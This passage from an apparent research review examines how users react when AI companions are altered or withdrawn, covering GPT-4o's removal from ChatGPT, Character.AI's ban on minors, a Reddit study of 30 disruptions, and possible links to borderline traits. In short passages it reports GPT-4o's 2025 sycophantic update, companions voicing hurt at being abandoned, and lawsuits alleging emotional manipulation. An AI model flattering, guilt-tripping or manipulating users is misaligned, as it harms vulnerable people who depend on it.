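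Sometimes the companion helped. The woman's companion urged her to seek comfort from other users, much as a therapist might have. But Soulmate had not planned a farewell that would have made every companion respond this way, and a different reply could have made things worse. Knox and colleagues cite reports of companions that told users they were hurt by being abandoned or afraid of it. A user who hears this in the final week may feel guilty as well as bereaved.

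Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose that AI companions, like some therapies, should have an ending that people know about from the start. Their example is a cloud-shaped companion with a limited life. Knox and colleagues expect that people who have bonded with a companion might object strongly to a built-in death. They mention a gentler ending from the 1990s toy Tamagotchi, a digital pet that could grow up, find a partner and leave without dying.

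## The removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days, and removed it again in February 2026 with two weeks' notice. ChatGPT stayed open throughout, and a newer model answered in GPT-4o's place. This case tests the fourth prediction better than Replika did because users could compare the replacement with the original, and some of them got the original back.

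### Two removals

GPT-4o changed several times while keeping its name. OpenAI introduced it in May 2024, and the version in ChatGPT had five major updates in its first year, as Willison (2025) notes. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the best-known update, on 25 April 2025, made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the update as too flattering or agreeable. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the later and longer account, also named emotional over-reliance as a safety concern.

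Few people could have become attached to the flattering version in three days, so the rollback is little evidence of how users react to losing a warm companion. But it shows that OpenAI considered excessive agreeableness a safety problem before releasing its next model.

GPT-5 became the default model in ChatGPT on 6–7 August 2025, and most users lost access to GPT-4o. A student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. By that Sunday, Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back. Only paying users got it, and Altman said OpenAI would watch how many people used it before deciding how long to keep it.

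In late September, users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that another model was answering some of their emotional or sensitive messages. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's history of the campaign to save GPT-4o, reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, publicly explained this as a safety measure, and the practice continued.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said it had restored the model in August 2025 because some paying users needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It said it had since improved the personality of newer models and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. It also reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and said that retiring it would let the company concentrate on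 the models most people used.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates that the 0.1% of users who still chose GPT-4o amounted to about 100,000 people. Campaigners objected that free users could not select the model and that ChatGPT kept switching paying users to GPT-5, so they had to change back by hand. Most people had moved on, but the percentage understates GPT-4o's popularity among those with access. If only one user in twenty could select it, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access.

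Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025. According to 量子位, seven more lawsuits in November alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. Cole (2026) reports in *Tell Everyone* on a lawsuit over the death of a man who had allegedly become emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. OpenAI did not mention the lawsuits when it announced GPT-4o's retirement, so it is unknown whether they influenced the decision.

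After 13 February, GPT-4o remained available through OpenAI's API, the service that lets developers connect their own software to a model. OpenAI is ending this access in stages, and planned to withdraw the original May 2024 version on 23 October 2026. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) confirms that OpenAI switched off a group of older models that day. *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (Digital Matters, 2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for the rest of GPT-4o. As of early December 2026, users with some technical skill can still talk to the model outside ChatGPT.

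### What the protesters wanted

Lai collected public English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read all 1,482 posts and sorted them into categories. About 27% expressed relational attachment, for example by calling GPT-4o a friend or a unique personality. About 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% expressed both. The rest included many posts that fitted none of the study's categories.

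The posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each, so a few busy campaigners could have influenced the percentages. Some complaints were purely practical. One person who used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business called its removal without notice a huge blow. Such a loss could anger people with any attachment style.

Lai then asked why individual complaints had become a collective protest, and used a program to search the posts for language about losing choice, users' rights, and a lost relationship. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% also made a claim about rights, compared with 15% of the others. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were not significantly more likely to contain language about grief or betrayal (19% against 13%). Lai concludes that private grievances turned into a protest over rights because OpenAI took away users' choice.

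The data support a weaker conclusion. The increase came almost entirely from 31 posts that used strong words such as "forced" or "imposed", and 52% of those posts made a claim about rights. In 41 posts that described the loss of choice more mildly, the rate was 15%, the same as in posts with little or no language about losing choice. Someone who complains of being forced is already close to making a claim about rights, so the two measures may overlap. The study also did not follow anyone over time, and every post already carried a campaign hashtag.

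A user can demand the right to choose a model without grieving for the one removed, just as a Replika subscriber could ask for a refund without missing the companion. A researcher who counts every protest as distress at separation will overestimate how many users were attached.

Expressions of attachment also differed by language. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August, most of them from X. Attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. The English posts contained more jokes, insults and criticism of OpenAI. Naito attributes the difference to culture, on the theory that Japanese people define themselves more through their relationships and English speakers more as independent individuals.

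Naito did not measure how any of the writers saw themselves. His method also probably exaggerated the difference. He and a GPT-5 model sorted the posts separately, and he made the final decision on the 27 they disagreed about. Unclear posts went into whichever category had the stronger emotional tone, and posts with an unclear emotional tone were more common in Japanese. This rule is unlikely to explain a gap of 40 percentage points, but a study of borderline traits should compare people who write in the same language. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a difference in how people express themselves for a difference in personality.

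### Companions on Reddit

In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) studied a Reddit community for people in relationships with AI, which had more than 27,000 members. They used software to group 1,506 of its top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025 by subject. About 17% concerned model updates and loss. Around a quarter of those (68 posts) were about rupture and bereavement. In the others, people compared versions, exchanged ways to preserve a companion, or discussed subscription costs and changes of voice.

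Top-ranked posts are the ones other members liked, so these proportions do not measure how often members felt each emotion. The posts show how much of the community depended on a general assistant, with 36.7% mentioning ChatGPT or OpenAI as a companion platform and 1.6% mentioning Replika. Many of these users had never chosen a product sold as a companion. About 10% of posts described a relationship that began by accident, often while the person was using AI for work, and 6.5% described one the person had sought.

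In August 2025, some users felt that their companion had gone, while others felt that it had survived the change. One wrote that their companions were "nothing like themselves" on GPT-5. Another, who had kept diaries, saved conversations and a daily ritual, felt that they and their companion had never lost each other. GPT-5 reportedly replied to a third user that it was not the same companion and would not pretend to be. A reply like this could easily strengthen a user's feeling that the companion is no longer the same one.

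The difference matters for the second prediction, that users will devalue the companion, because people who regard GPT-5 as a stranger can dislike it without devaluing their old companion. One user in Lai's study said that a companion called Rui was not Rui without GPT-4o. Users who think a companion's identity depends on its memories and shared history are a better test, because they see GPT-5 as the same companion behaving differently.

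As with Replika, users directed much of their anger at others rather than at the companion. Lai found that users accused those in charge, both people and institutions, of cruelty and betrayal, and one addressed Altman by name. In the Reddit community, a user cried for a long time after their "AI husband" rejected them for the first time in ten months of marriage, but blamed unnamed others for changing GPT-4o. These users still loved the companion they had known, and although they may have idealised it, they had not gone on to devalue it.

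The third prediction, that users will make urgent efforts to undo the loss, has more support. One user applied for 13-hour work shifts to pay for the subscription that would bring their companion back. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that before the second removal, others used the API to set up their own versions of GPT-4o at home and trained them on the original. Lai found few such stories on X in August and suggests that users could not imagine their companion on another service. Another likely reason is that people posted under #keep4o to get the model back from OpenAI. The Reddit community existed to help members maintain their relationships, so its posts unsurprisingly contained more advice about moving a companion.

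GPT-4o's return in August gives some evidence on the fourth prediction, that users will idealise a restored companion. One member of the Reddit community called the week without it crushing and the day it came back one of the five best days of their life. Another complained that ChatGPT had become much stricter since the restoration and would hardly go further than a kiss. The first user's joy fits renewed idealisation, but it also fits ordinary relief. The second user could see faults in the restored companion. Because different people wrote the two posts, they do not show how any one user's opinion changed between July and September.

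### A user with the diagnosis

Pataranutaporn and colleagues quote one user who says they have borderline personality disorder. This user finds talking to people exhausting, because it means constantly looking for threats and insults and countering those thoughts with methods learned in therapy. Their mind is quiet when they talk to the AI companion. They say these conversations give them energy to talk to their human friends, and that they could live without the companion, although it improves their life every day.

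The user's relief resembles that of the patients whom the other players favoured in Cyberball. But the user values the companion while keeping up friendships and does not depend on it for everything, so the post does not read like the search for a saviour that Gunderson described.

This is a single post, which the researchers chose to illustrate the benefits of companions, and it does not describe an update. Someone whose companion has never given them a reason to look for threats may not know how they would feel if it suddenly became curt. Still, the post shows that a user can report the diagnosis and enjoy a companion without describing it as perfect or indispensable.

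### Measuring empathy

Many protesters said that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, using 14 conversations that a clinical psychologist had scripted. Eight were about mental health and six were about companionship. In one, a lonely retiree gradually comes to depend on the AI. Each script had ten user messages, in which the person usually described a problem, pressed for advice, became more attached and then reached some kind of resolution.

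The researchers ran every script five times on each of GPT-4o, o4-mini (a reasoning model) and GPT-5-mini (a smaller version of GPT-5), which produced 2,100 replies. They gave all three models the same short instruction to be supportive, warm and honest about their limits.

Another language model then scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities, taking the earlier messages into account. Empathy meant recognising the user's emotional state, reflecting it back and treating it as valid. The average scores were as follows, with p giving the probability of differences at least this large if the models did not really differ:

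| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | .115 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | .001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | < .001 |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | .016 |
| Consistency | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | .142 |
| Boundary safety | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | .062 |

The lack of a significant difference does not prove that the models are equal, but it makes a large loss of empathy, as the researchers defined it, unlikely. By a standard approximation that treats the conversations as independent, GPT-5-mini's true average could be from about 0.1 points below GPT-4o's to 0.3 points above it. In the mental health scripts alone, the models differed significantly, with the newer ones scoring slightly higher.

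The models did differ in how they handled risk. In the script about the retiree, GPT-4o's score for crisis detection fell from 10 to 4 by the eighth message, while GPT-5-mini's stayed close to 10. GPT-4o was also slower to recognise danger in the most serious scripts. However, GPT-5-mini was more willing to give advice that should come from a professional. In a script about panic attacks, it scored 7.64 for advice safety, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook this change in handling risk for a loss of empathy.

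One of the two reasons the researchers suggest for the mistake is that GPT-4o's replies varied more, so users may have remembered a few moments of unusual understanding and forgotten the mediocre ones. But its empathy scores were only slightly more spread out than GPT-5-mini's (a standard deviation of 0.73 against 0.63), and o4-mini's were more spread out than either (0.81), yet users didn't love o4-mini. The researchers reply that few people used o4-mini as a companion, which is plausible but leaves the explanation untested. The large difference in variability was in crisis detection, which is not what users said they missed.

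The other suggestion is that GPT-4o's steady refusal to give risky advice felt like care, as a therapist's firm boundaries can. This is hard to reconcile with complaints that the newer models were too cautious. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, a small ethnographic study of the online debate, reports that many users found GPT-5's voice condescending and paternalistic. OpenAI also acknowledged in January that it still needed to work on "overly cautious or preachy responses".

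### What the scripts could miss

Most protesters were comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August and with GPT-5.2 in early 2026, and the study tested neither replacement. It also tested GPT-4o through the API, whereas ChatGPT used a custom version that OpenAI kept updating. A difference between the models in ChatGPT might therefore not have appeared in the test.

All three models had a median score of 9 out of 10. With scores this high, the scale is poor at distinguishing a kind reply from one that a user would remember for months. There is also a conflict of interest, because the scoring software is a product of a company that Michael Keeman founded. The researchers had not yet compared its scores with those of human clinicians, and they cite evidence that language models can favour a reply because it sounds apologetic.

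A bigger limitation is that the scripted user has no history with the companion. Suppose a user writes that they have failed an exam again. The companion could use their pet name and ask whether it was the statistics exam they had been dreading. Or it could say that this must be disappointing and that it makes sense to feel discouraged. A judge who knows nothing about the relationship could reasonably give the second reply a 9 for empathy. The user might find that reply cold, because the companion had answered in the first way for months.

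The study's scripted users also could not react, since their next message was the same whatever the model had written. In a real conversation, a stiff reply may make someone guarded, and the next reply may then be stiffer still. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe users who gradually shape a companion's manner to suit them by telling it when a reply feels too sterile and praising the replies they like. An update can undo these adjustments even if the new model is just as kind to new users.

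The word "empathy" may have caused part of the disagreement too. Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* explains that people use the word for several things, including catching someone else's emotion, understanding their perspective and feeling concern for them. Users who said GPT-5 lacked empathy could have meant humour, warmth or the feeling of being known. If so, the study accurately measured something other than what those users meant.

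### Did users devalue the replacement, or notice a real change?

If the replacement was much the same, users must have judged it more harshly because it was not GPT-4o. The empathy scores and the reaction to later models support this reading. OpenAI gave GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer personalities, yet some users still found them cold. One wrote on X that any model can say "I love you" but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. In the model of Story and colleagues, someone who has decided that another person is bad explains away that person's kindness in the same way. People who miss a former partner may also do this.

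There is also good evidence that the models differed. OpenAI used feedback from users who preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth to change its next models. People who used ChatGPT for work also complained, including about its manner, and those who had no companion to mourn had less reason to imagine a difference. By early 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the newer model had additional guardrails to detect possible health concerns and discourage the kinds of relationships people had formed with GPT-4o. For someone in such a relationship, that is a large change, even if the model always refuses politely.

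In September 2025, users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that a different model was answering them, and OpenAI then confirmed it. This is the closest thing to a blind test of whether users could tell the models apart. They may have recognised the difference in tone, which would be strong evidence that they could. But Altman had said in August that ChatGPT would start to display which model it was using, so some may have read the label instead.

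Users also report changes when none is known to have happened. One person in the Reddit community felt that their companion was a little different after every break. Such reports may reflect an unannounced change by the company, chance variation in replies, or an anxious user looking harder for signs of coldness. Some users' suspicions in September were correct, but this doesn't show how often the same users suspected changes that hadn't happened.

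On balance, a real change in the model better explains users' reactions in August 2025. It is less clear how much users were reacting to GPT-5.2 itself, which OpenAI had made warmer, and how much to the loss of its predecessor. The same person might do both, noticing a modest difference and then judging everything the new model does by that difference. The empathy study cannot rule this out because it involved no users.

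A better experiment would have each model continue long-term users' own conversations, with the same stored memories and instructions. Participants would rate the replies without knowing which model had written them, then rate them again after being told. If they could not tell the models apart at first but despised the newer one once they saw its name, that would be devaluation of the replacement. The researchers could also measure borderline traits and attachment beforehand to see whose ratings changed most.

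### Did the August reversal teach users to protest?

Users protested in August and got GPT-4o back within days, so they had good reason to conclude that protest works. Altman encouraged that conclusion by thanking them for their feedback and their "passion". He had also made the model's future depend on how many people used it, which helps explain why campaigners fiercely disputed the 0.1% usage figure in January.

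The response to the second removal is consistent with this lesson. When OpenAI announced it, users revived an old petition, posted screenshots of cancelled subscriptions and sent thousands of messages to a live podcast on which Altman was a guest. The petition passed 20,000 signatures and had 23,930 by 11 October 2026, according to 量子位. But it had opened in April 2025, before GPT-4o was first removed. Users also had two weeks' notice in 2026 and an organised campaign to join, so they might have protested just as strongly without the earlier success. Lai's posts end on 14 August, too early to show what people learned from the reversal.

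The timing also resembles Gunderson's account, in which people are most hostile while the other person seems about to leave. The cancellations and the many messages came before 13 February. On 28 February, about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters, with hundreds of paper cranes and messages about how GPT-4o had helped people in their daily lives. This sequence is weak evidence for a clinical explanation, because campaigners against any decision tend to protest most while they can still change it.

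The August reversal probably also made the second removal closer to an ambiguous loss than the first, although OpenAI had announced it clearly. GPT-4o had already come back once and was still available through the API, so users had reason to hope that it would return again. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users who thought a loss was reversible tended to keep trying to fix it. Users could reasonably infer from public information that GPT-4o might return, even without an unusually strong fear of abandonment.

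Some people have kept campaigning through more than a year of failures, which suggests that the August success is not all that keeps them going. They now ask for less. 量子位 traces their demands from restoring GPT-4o, to not letting another model answer under its name, to publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so that others could run it. In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI at least to promise not to delete the weights. People who expected protest to bring the companion back to ChatGPT would have little reason to settle for that.

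OpenAI has not responded to these requests. Its competitor Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists, and it let paying users keep using Claude Opus 3 after retiring it in January 2026. A similar promise from OpenAI might comfort people who fear that GPT-4o will be destroyed, but it could also keep others waiting for a companion the company has no plan to bring back.

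## Thirty changes and closures compared

Replika lost a feature without warning, Soulmate closed after a week's notice, and OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model. These cases differ in too many ways for a comparison of any two to show which difference hurt users most. Do and colleagues therefore compiled 30 disruptions on 19 platforms from February 2023 to May 2026, and measured how Reddit communities reacted to 19 of them.

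To find the events, they started with 152 Google Play apps that people could use for companionship and kept the 79 with at least a million downloads. They searched the web and the news for changes to these apps, and separately for services that had already closed. They counted an event only if users had lost access completely or there was a record of users objecting to it. The list leaves out changes that nobody minded, so the study probably overstates how strongly people react to a typical update.

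### Types, reasons and risk factors

The researchers sorted the events into six types according to what changed:

| Type | Events | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of a service, character or model | 11 | Character.AI removes copyrighted characters |
| New underlying model | 4 | Character.AI introduces PipSqueak 2 |
| Removal of a feature | 1 | Replika removes erotic role-play |
| Less interaction, or less of it kept | 7 | Chai shows only the last 14 days of chat |
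| Narrower range of permitted interaction | 5 | Character.AI restricts romantic chats for teenagers |
| Loss of one way to reach the companion | 2 | Talkie leaves the iPhone |

Safety or regulation was a reason for 15 of the changes, business circumstances for 11 and product development for 5, with one event counted twice. Sometimes the pressure came from a third party, as when Janitor AI lost its connection to an outside model because of the supplier's terms. Its users depended on a company they had no dealings with. In Story and colleagues' model, an obvious outside cause can stop someone from blaming the companion, but Do and colleagues did not test whether the reason for a change affected the reaction.

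They did test four risk factors, and rated each event high or low on every one:

- **Relational discontinuity:** the change removes or severely restricts something that users relied on to continue the relationship (high in 22 of the 30 events).
- **Population vulnerability:** the change directly affects people who are vulnerable because of their age, health or stage of development (9 events).
- **Communication deficit:** the company does not adequately explain the change beforehand (20 events).
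- **Transition-support deficit:** the company offers no practical help, such as a copy of past conversations, a refund or access to the old model (22 events).

Two researchers rated the events independently and largely agreed. They used only facts available before or at the time of the change, because judging a group's vulnerability by its members' later distress would have made the prediction circular.

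Relational discontinuity differs from identity discontinuity. The researchers rated PipSqueak 2 low on relational discontinuity because users could still do everything they had done before, even though many complained that their characters had changed. They rated three of the four model changes low. The clinical account predicts that users will turn on a companion mainly when it is still there but has become colder, a situation that relational discontinuity largely fails to capture.

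### How the study measured a reaction

For each of the 19 events, the researchers collected posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it, about 7.1 million in all. Software classified each one by whether it expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. The researchers also used a list of words associated with grief to score how emotionally aroused and how positive the language was. They then calculated a daily figure for each measure.

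Anxiety on a forum might rise for reasons unrelated to the companion, such as alarming news. To allow for this, the researchers followed three other Reddit communities, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, over the same days. If anxiety rose there too, the model's estimate of the disruption's effect would be smaller.

The method is called an interrupted time series. In simplified form, the model for each day is:

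expected score = baseline + earlier trend + adjustment for the control communities + level change + (slope change × days since the disruption)

The last two terms apply only after the disruption. The level change is the immediate jump, and the slope change is the difference between the trend afterwards and the trend before. Suppose that for months, 5% of a forum's daily posts have expressed anxiety. If the share jumps to 7% on the day of an update, the level change is two percentage points. If the share then falls by 0.2 points a day, the slope change is −0.2 points a day, and the share returns to 5% after ten days. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) uses the same two measures to study a Reddit community after the release of GPT-5.

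Do and colleagues estimated all 19 events in one model. Each event had its own result, but the model pulled the results of events with the same risk factors towards one another, so that one unusual fortnight on a small forum would not have too much influence.

### The average event

The main results are changes in odds, meaning the number of posts that express something divided by the number that don't. For an event with average levels of all four risk factors, the immediate changes were as follows:

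| Expression | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
| Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |
| Suicidal thoughts | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |

These changes are modest. If 5% of posts expressed anxiety before the event, a 10.1% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 5.5%. Emotional arousal in grief-related language also rose by 0.23 standard deviations. Loneliness and depression showed no reliable change immediately after an average event.

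The intervals for suicidal thoughts and grief both include zero. The researchers still reported these results because they controlled a different kind of error, getting an effect's direction wrong. For each effect, they calculated the probability that its true direction was the opposite of the estimate. They ranked the effects from most to least certain and kept as many as they could while the average probability of a wrong direction stayed at or below 5%. This left 22 effects, and about one of them is expected to have the wrong direction.

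Suicidal expression and the grief measure both likely rose after an average event, but the size of each rise is very uncertain. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the chance of no rise at about 4% for suicidal expression and about 10% for the grief measure.

The software is another source of uncertainty. It was about 90% accurate in earlier tests and judges posts by short sequences of words. A user who writes that an update killed their companion might use similar words to someone in a crisis, so some of the rise in suicidal expression may come from how people describe losing a chatbot. The researchers treat the results as changes in what a community writes, not in its members' mental health.

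After the first day, the odds of stress fell by about 0.4% a day relative to the earlier trend. At that rate, the initial rise would take about 15 days to disappear, slightly longer than the study followed each event. The study therefore cannot show how many people were still upset a month later.

### What made reactions worse

Two of the risk factors went with clearly worse immediate reactions. The percentages below compare the odds after events rated high on a factor with those after events rated low, with the other factors held constant:

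| Expression | High relational discontinuity | No transition help |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | +46% | No reliable difference |
| Loneliness | +35% | +49% |
| Stress | +12% | No reliable difference |
| Depression | +10% | +8% |

Only the first figure and the two for loneliness have intervals that exclude zero, and those intervals are wide. The extra loneliness after a change without transition help could be from 7% to 108%. It faded by about 3.8% a day, fast enough to disappear in ten or eleven days.

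The study can't establish that letting users download old conversations prevents loneliness, because companies that offer such help may also treat their users better in other ways. But the result makes sense if part of the distress comes from losing the shared history as well as the companion.

Grief-related language was more positive after events with high relational discontinuity, though the interval for this difference includes zero. Users may have been writing tributes to companions they had lost, as Soulmate's users did. If most had come to despise their companions, their language would probably have become more negative. However, the score does not show whether a kind word was about the companion, the company or another user.

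Poor communication made no reliable difference at first. Depression then rose about 1.4% a day faster after badly explained changes than after well-explained ones, which would add up to roughly 20% over two weeks, but the interval for this difference also includes zero. Kim and colleagues found a clearer benefit from a warning in their experiment.

The timing of the measurements may explain why the benefit of notice was hard to see. The model uses a single starting date for each event and does not separate the announcement from the change itself. Users who have notice may be most upset when they hear the news, like the Soulmate user who cried all night. If the starting date is the day the service closes, their first reaction becomes part of the baseline.

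### No clear effect of vulnerability

Events affecting groups that the researchers had rated as vulnerable did not have reliably larger effects than other events, either immediately or over the following days. This is some evidence against the idea that vulnerable people react more strongly to losing a companion, but it does not settle the matter, partly because the researchers rated events rather than individual people. They rated nine events high because the service or the change concerned children, teenagers or people with health problems. Replika's update, for instance, affected general users, so a very lonely user and a contented one fell under the same rating.

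The ratings did not take borderline traits into account. A forum's average can also hide a strong reaction in a few members. In the earlier example, the share of anxious posts rose from 5% to 5.5%. Every member might have become slightly more anxious, or one member in twenty might have gone from expressing anxiety in 10% of their posts to 20% while nobody else changed. The fifth prediction, that people with stronger borderline traits react more strongly, concerns this difference.

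The comparison was also statistically weak because there were only 19 events for the 16 possible combinations of four two-level factors. The results tables list only effects that passed the error control, so they do not show how large a difference the data could rule out. Do and colleagues acknowledge that the vulnerable and other events were unevenly distributed, but still recommend extra preparation and support for vulnerable users.

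Poonsiriwong and colleagues give another reason to look at individuals. In the Reddit posts they studied, people who had been through similar changes reacted very differently. Some looked for a technical fix, some grieved and some left. The researchers found that reactions depended more on how users interpreted the change than on the change itself. One user might see a safety filter as a temporary fault, while another might see it as the company forcing the companion to break up with them, so a single rating for the event cannot capture both reactions.

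### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

The best-known event involving a vulnerable group began on 29 October 2025, when Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people who use the service, reports that users have created more than 10 million characters and that anyone can talk to as many as they like, so a teenager might lose many companions at once. Users under 18 could still use the site to make things such as videos and stories.

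Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that the company faced several lawsuits over harm to young users, including at least one connected to a teenager's suicide, and an inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the company said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". The company was therefore concerned partly about the relationship itself, a concern that a better filter would not have removed.

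SiliconANGLE estimates that the ban affected about 10% of the service's 20 million users. The true share may be higher, but the company has consistently declined to give journalists figures on its users' ages.

Character.AI reduced minors' access in stages, unlike Soulmate and the makers of Moxie. It first limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit over the following weeks. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* says that the company consulted teenagers about how to announce the ban, gave users time to download their conversations and apologised to them in a letter. The company also arranged emotional support through the outside organisations Koko and ThroughLine, as KQED reported on the day the ban took effect.

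In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that assesses technology for children, says that time limits were better than an abrupt stop but that a more gradual reduction would have been safer. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at Berkeley, supported the ban but asked the state to warn parents that some children might feel as if their best friend had died. The California Department of Public Health's notice, *State Highlights Mental Health Resources for California Youth* (2025), is milder. It mentions possible "disruption or uncertainty" and says that experts were still assessing the effects.

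Nobody has compared gradually reducing access to a companion that people already loved with ending it abruptly. Cutting the hours each week might help a teenager get used to the loss. On Gunderson's account, it might also prolong the stage at which someone feels most threatened, because the companion is still there but less and less available.

The staged approach also makes the ban hard to study with a single starting date. A study that followed users for 14 days from the announcement would end on 12 November, before they lost open-ended chat. A study that started from 25 November would include the previous four weeks of distress and shrinking limits in its baseline.

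### What young users said

Harrison Dupré describes the reaction on Reddit in *Character.AI Users in Full Meltdown After Minors Banned From Chats*. Users who said they were minors were sad, worried and angry. Some blamed parents, while others blamed the developers or other teenagers. One wrote that the ban would not have happened if their peers had used AI normally. Others welcomed the ban. One, who had tried and failed to quit, called the app a drug and was glad to lose it.

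None of the comments Harrison Dupré quotes accuses a character of being cruel or false, as the second prediction would require. The user who called the app a drug was condemning the product, and one comment cannot show whether they had been praising it a week earlier. Another young user's view was mixed rather than split, since they felt that the service had held back their learning and social skills but that they still needed it.

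Poonsiriwong and colleagues also found that users commonly distinguished the companion from the company and blamed the company, in one case for tearing a companion apart "piece by piece". Several users called the Character.AI ban "absolute hell". Some people in the wider study, however, felt that the companion itself had ended the relationship. These users are the most likely to devalue it, but the study does not show how many did.

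*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) covers young people's experiences more broadly, drawing on 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions, apparently written by teenagers. Some posters objected to age restrictions because an app had helped them cope with poor mental health. Some proposed sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual content instead of a complete ban, which they feared would also remove the comfort and creativity they valued.

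Even a temporary loss of access could be very upsetting. One user had a panic attack on waking to find a site down. Another could not bear to wait for access to return, so they used an AI coding tool to build their own version of the platform. The third prediction describes this kind of urgent effort. But the researchers had searched for posts about attachment, distress and overuse, so their sample would contain few teenagers who were not much upset by losing access.

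They also inferred age from the text. On a test set, the researchers agreed with the software on 95% of the posts it labelled as teenagers', but it missed about a quarter of the posts they considered relevant. Some of the writers may have been adults. A ban also doesn't guarantee that minors have left. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* notes that young people can sign up with a false age and, anecdotally, still get in. Someone who did so in December would have a reason to stop describing themselves as a minor on Reddit, and researchers could then mistake their silence for recovery.

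### Borderline features in adolescence

Even with verified ages, it would be hard to tell which of these reactions were related to borderline traits. Teenagers are still working out who they are, changing friends, becoming independent of their parents and learning to handle frustration. A 15-year-old who adores a friend in March and can't stand them in April might have an early form of the disorder or might be developing normally. A diagnosis at that age requires a year of symptoms, whereas Character.AI's ban took less than four weeks from announcement to enforcement.

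Features that seem permanent may also go away, as they did for many patients in the five-year study of adolescents. A researcher who treated teenagers' scores from just before a ban as permanent would be wrong about many of them.

The companions can complicate the assessment. Namvarpour and colleagues describe users who tried out different pronouns with a chatbot before using them with people, and one who felt their personality becoming more like the character they played. Either might count as an unstable self-image on a questionnaire. A clinician would need to know whether the user was exploring an identity, absorbed in a role or persistently unsure who they were, and would probably have to ask again some months later.

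## Do people with borderline traits react more strongly?

Nobody appears to have tested the fifth prediction, that users with more pronounced borderline traits react more strongly to a disruption. Searches of medical and computer science databases up to early December 2026 found no study that measured borderline traits or diagnosis alongside attachment to, dependence on or loss of a chatbot. Liljedahl, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Possible Role and Function of AI Conversational Agents in Dialectical Behavior Therapy*, likewise know of no research on therapeutic chatbots for people with the disorder.

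There is only indirect evidence on borderline traits and AI companions. Collins and Grant (2025), in *Social media addiction and borderline personality disorder*, ran a survey about social media rather than AI companions, and *Narcissistic traits and emotional dependence on large language models among adolescents* deals with narcissistic rather than borderline traits. A study that tests the link directly is feasible.

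### The research on companion loss

*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez et al., 2026) reviews 14 studies of people whose AI companions had changed or disappeared, selected from 977 separate records found in a July 2026 search of four databases. Seven of the studies are qualitative, four are quantitative and three use mixed methods. When they mention anxiety, depressive symptoms or withdrawal, they rely largely on what users said in interviews or wrote online, not on formal diagnoses.

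The evidence on loss is smaller than even this collection of 14 studies suggests, because Alcívar Ponce and colleagues classify three of them as studies of ordinary use, with no actual disruption. One of those three analysed 28,951 online film reviews and surveyed 311 companion users. The reviewers considered only open-access papers, and their 14 do not include the Replika study by De Freitas and colleagues. They rated 13 of the 14 as high quality, but even a careful interview study with 25 users cannot show whether people with a disorder react differently from people without one.

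Do and colleagues did compare vulnerable groups with others and found no reliable difference, but they rated whole events, not individual users.

### Attachment anxiety

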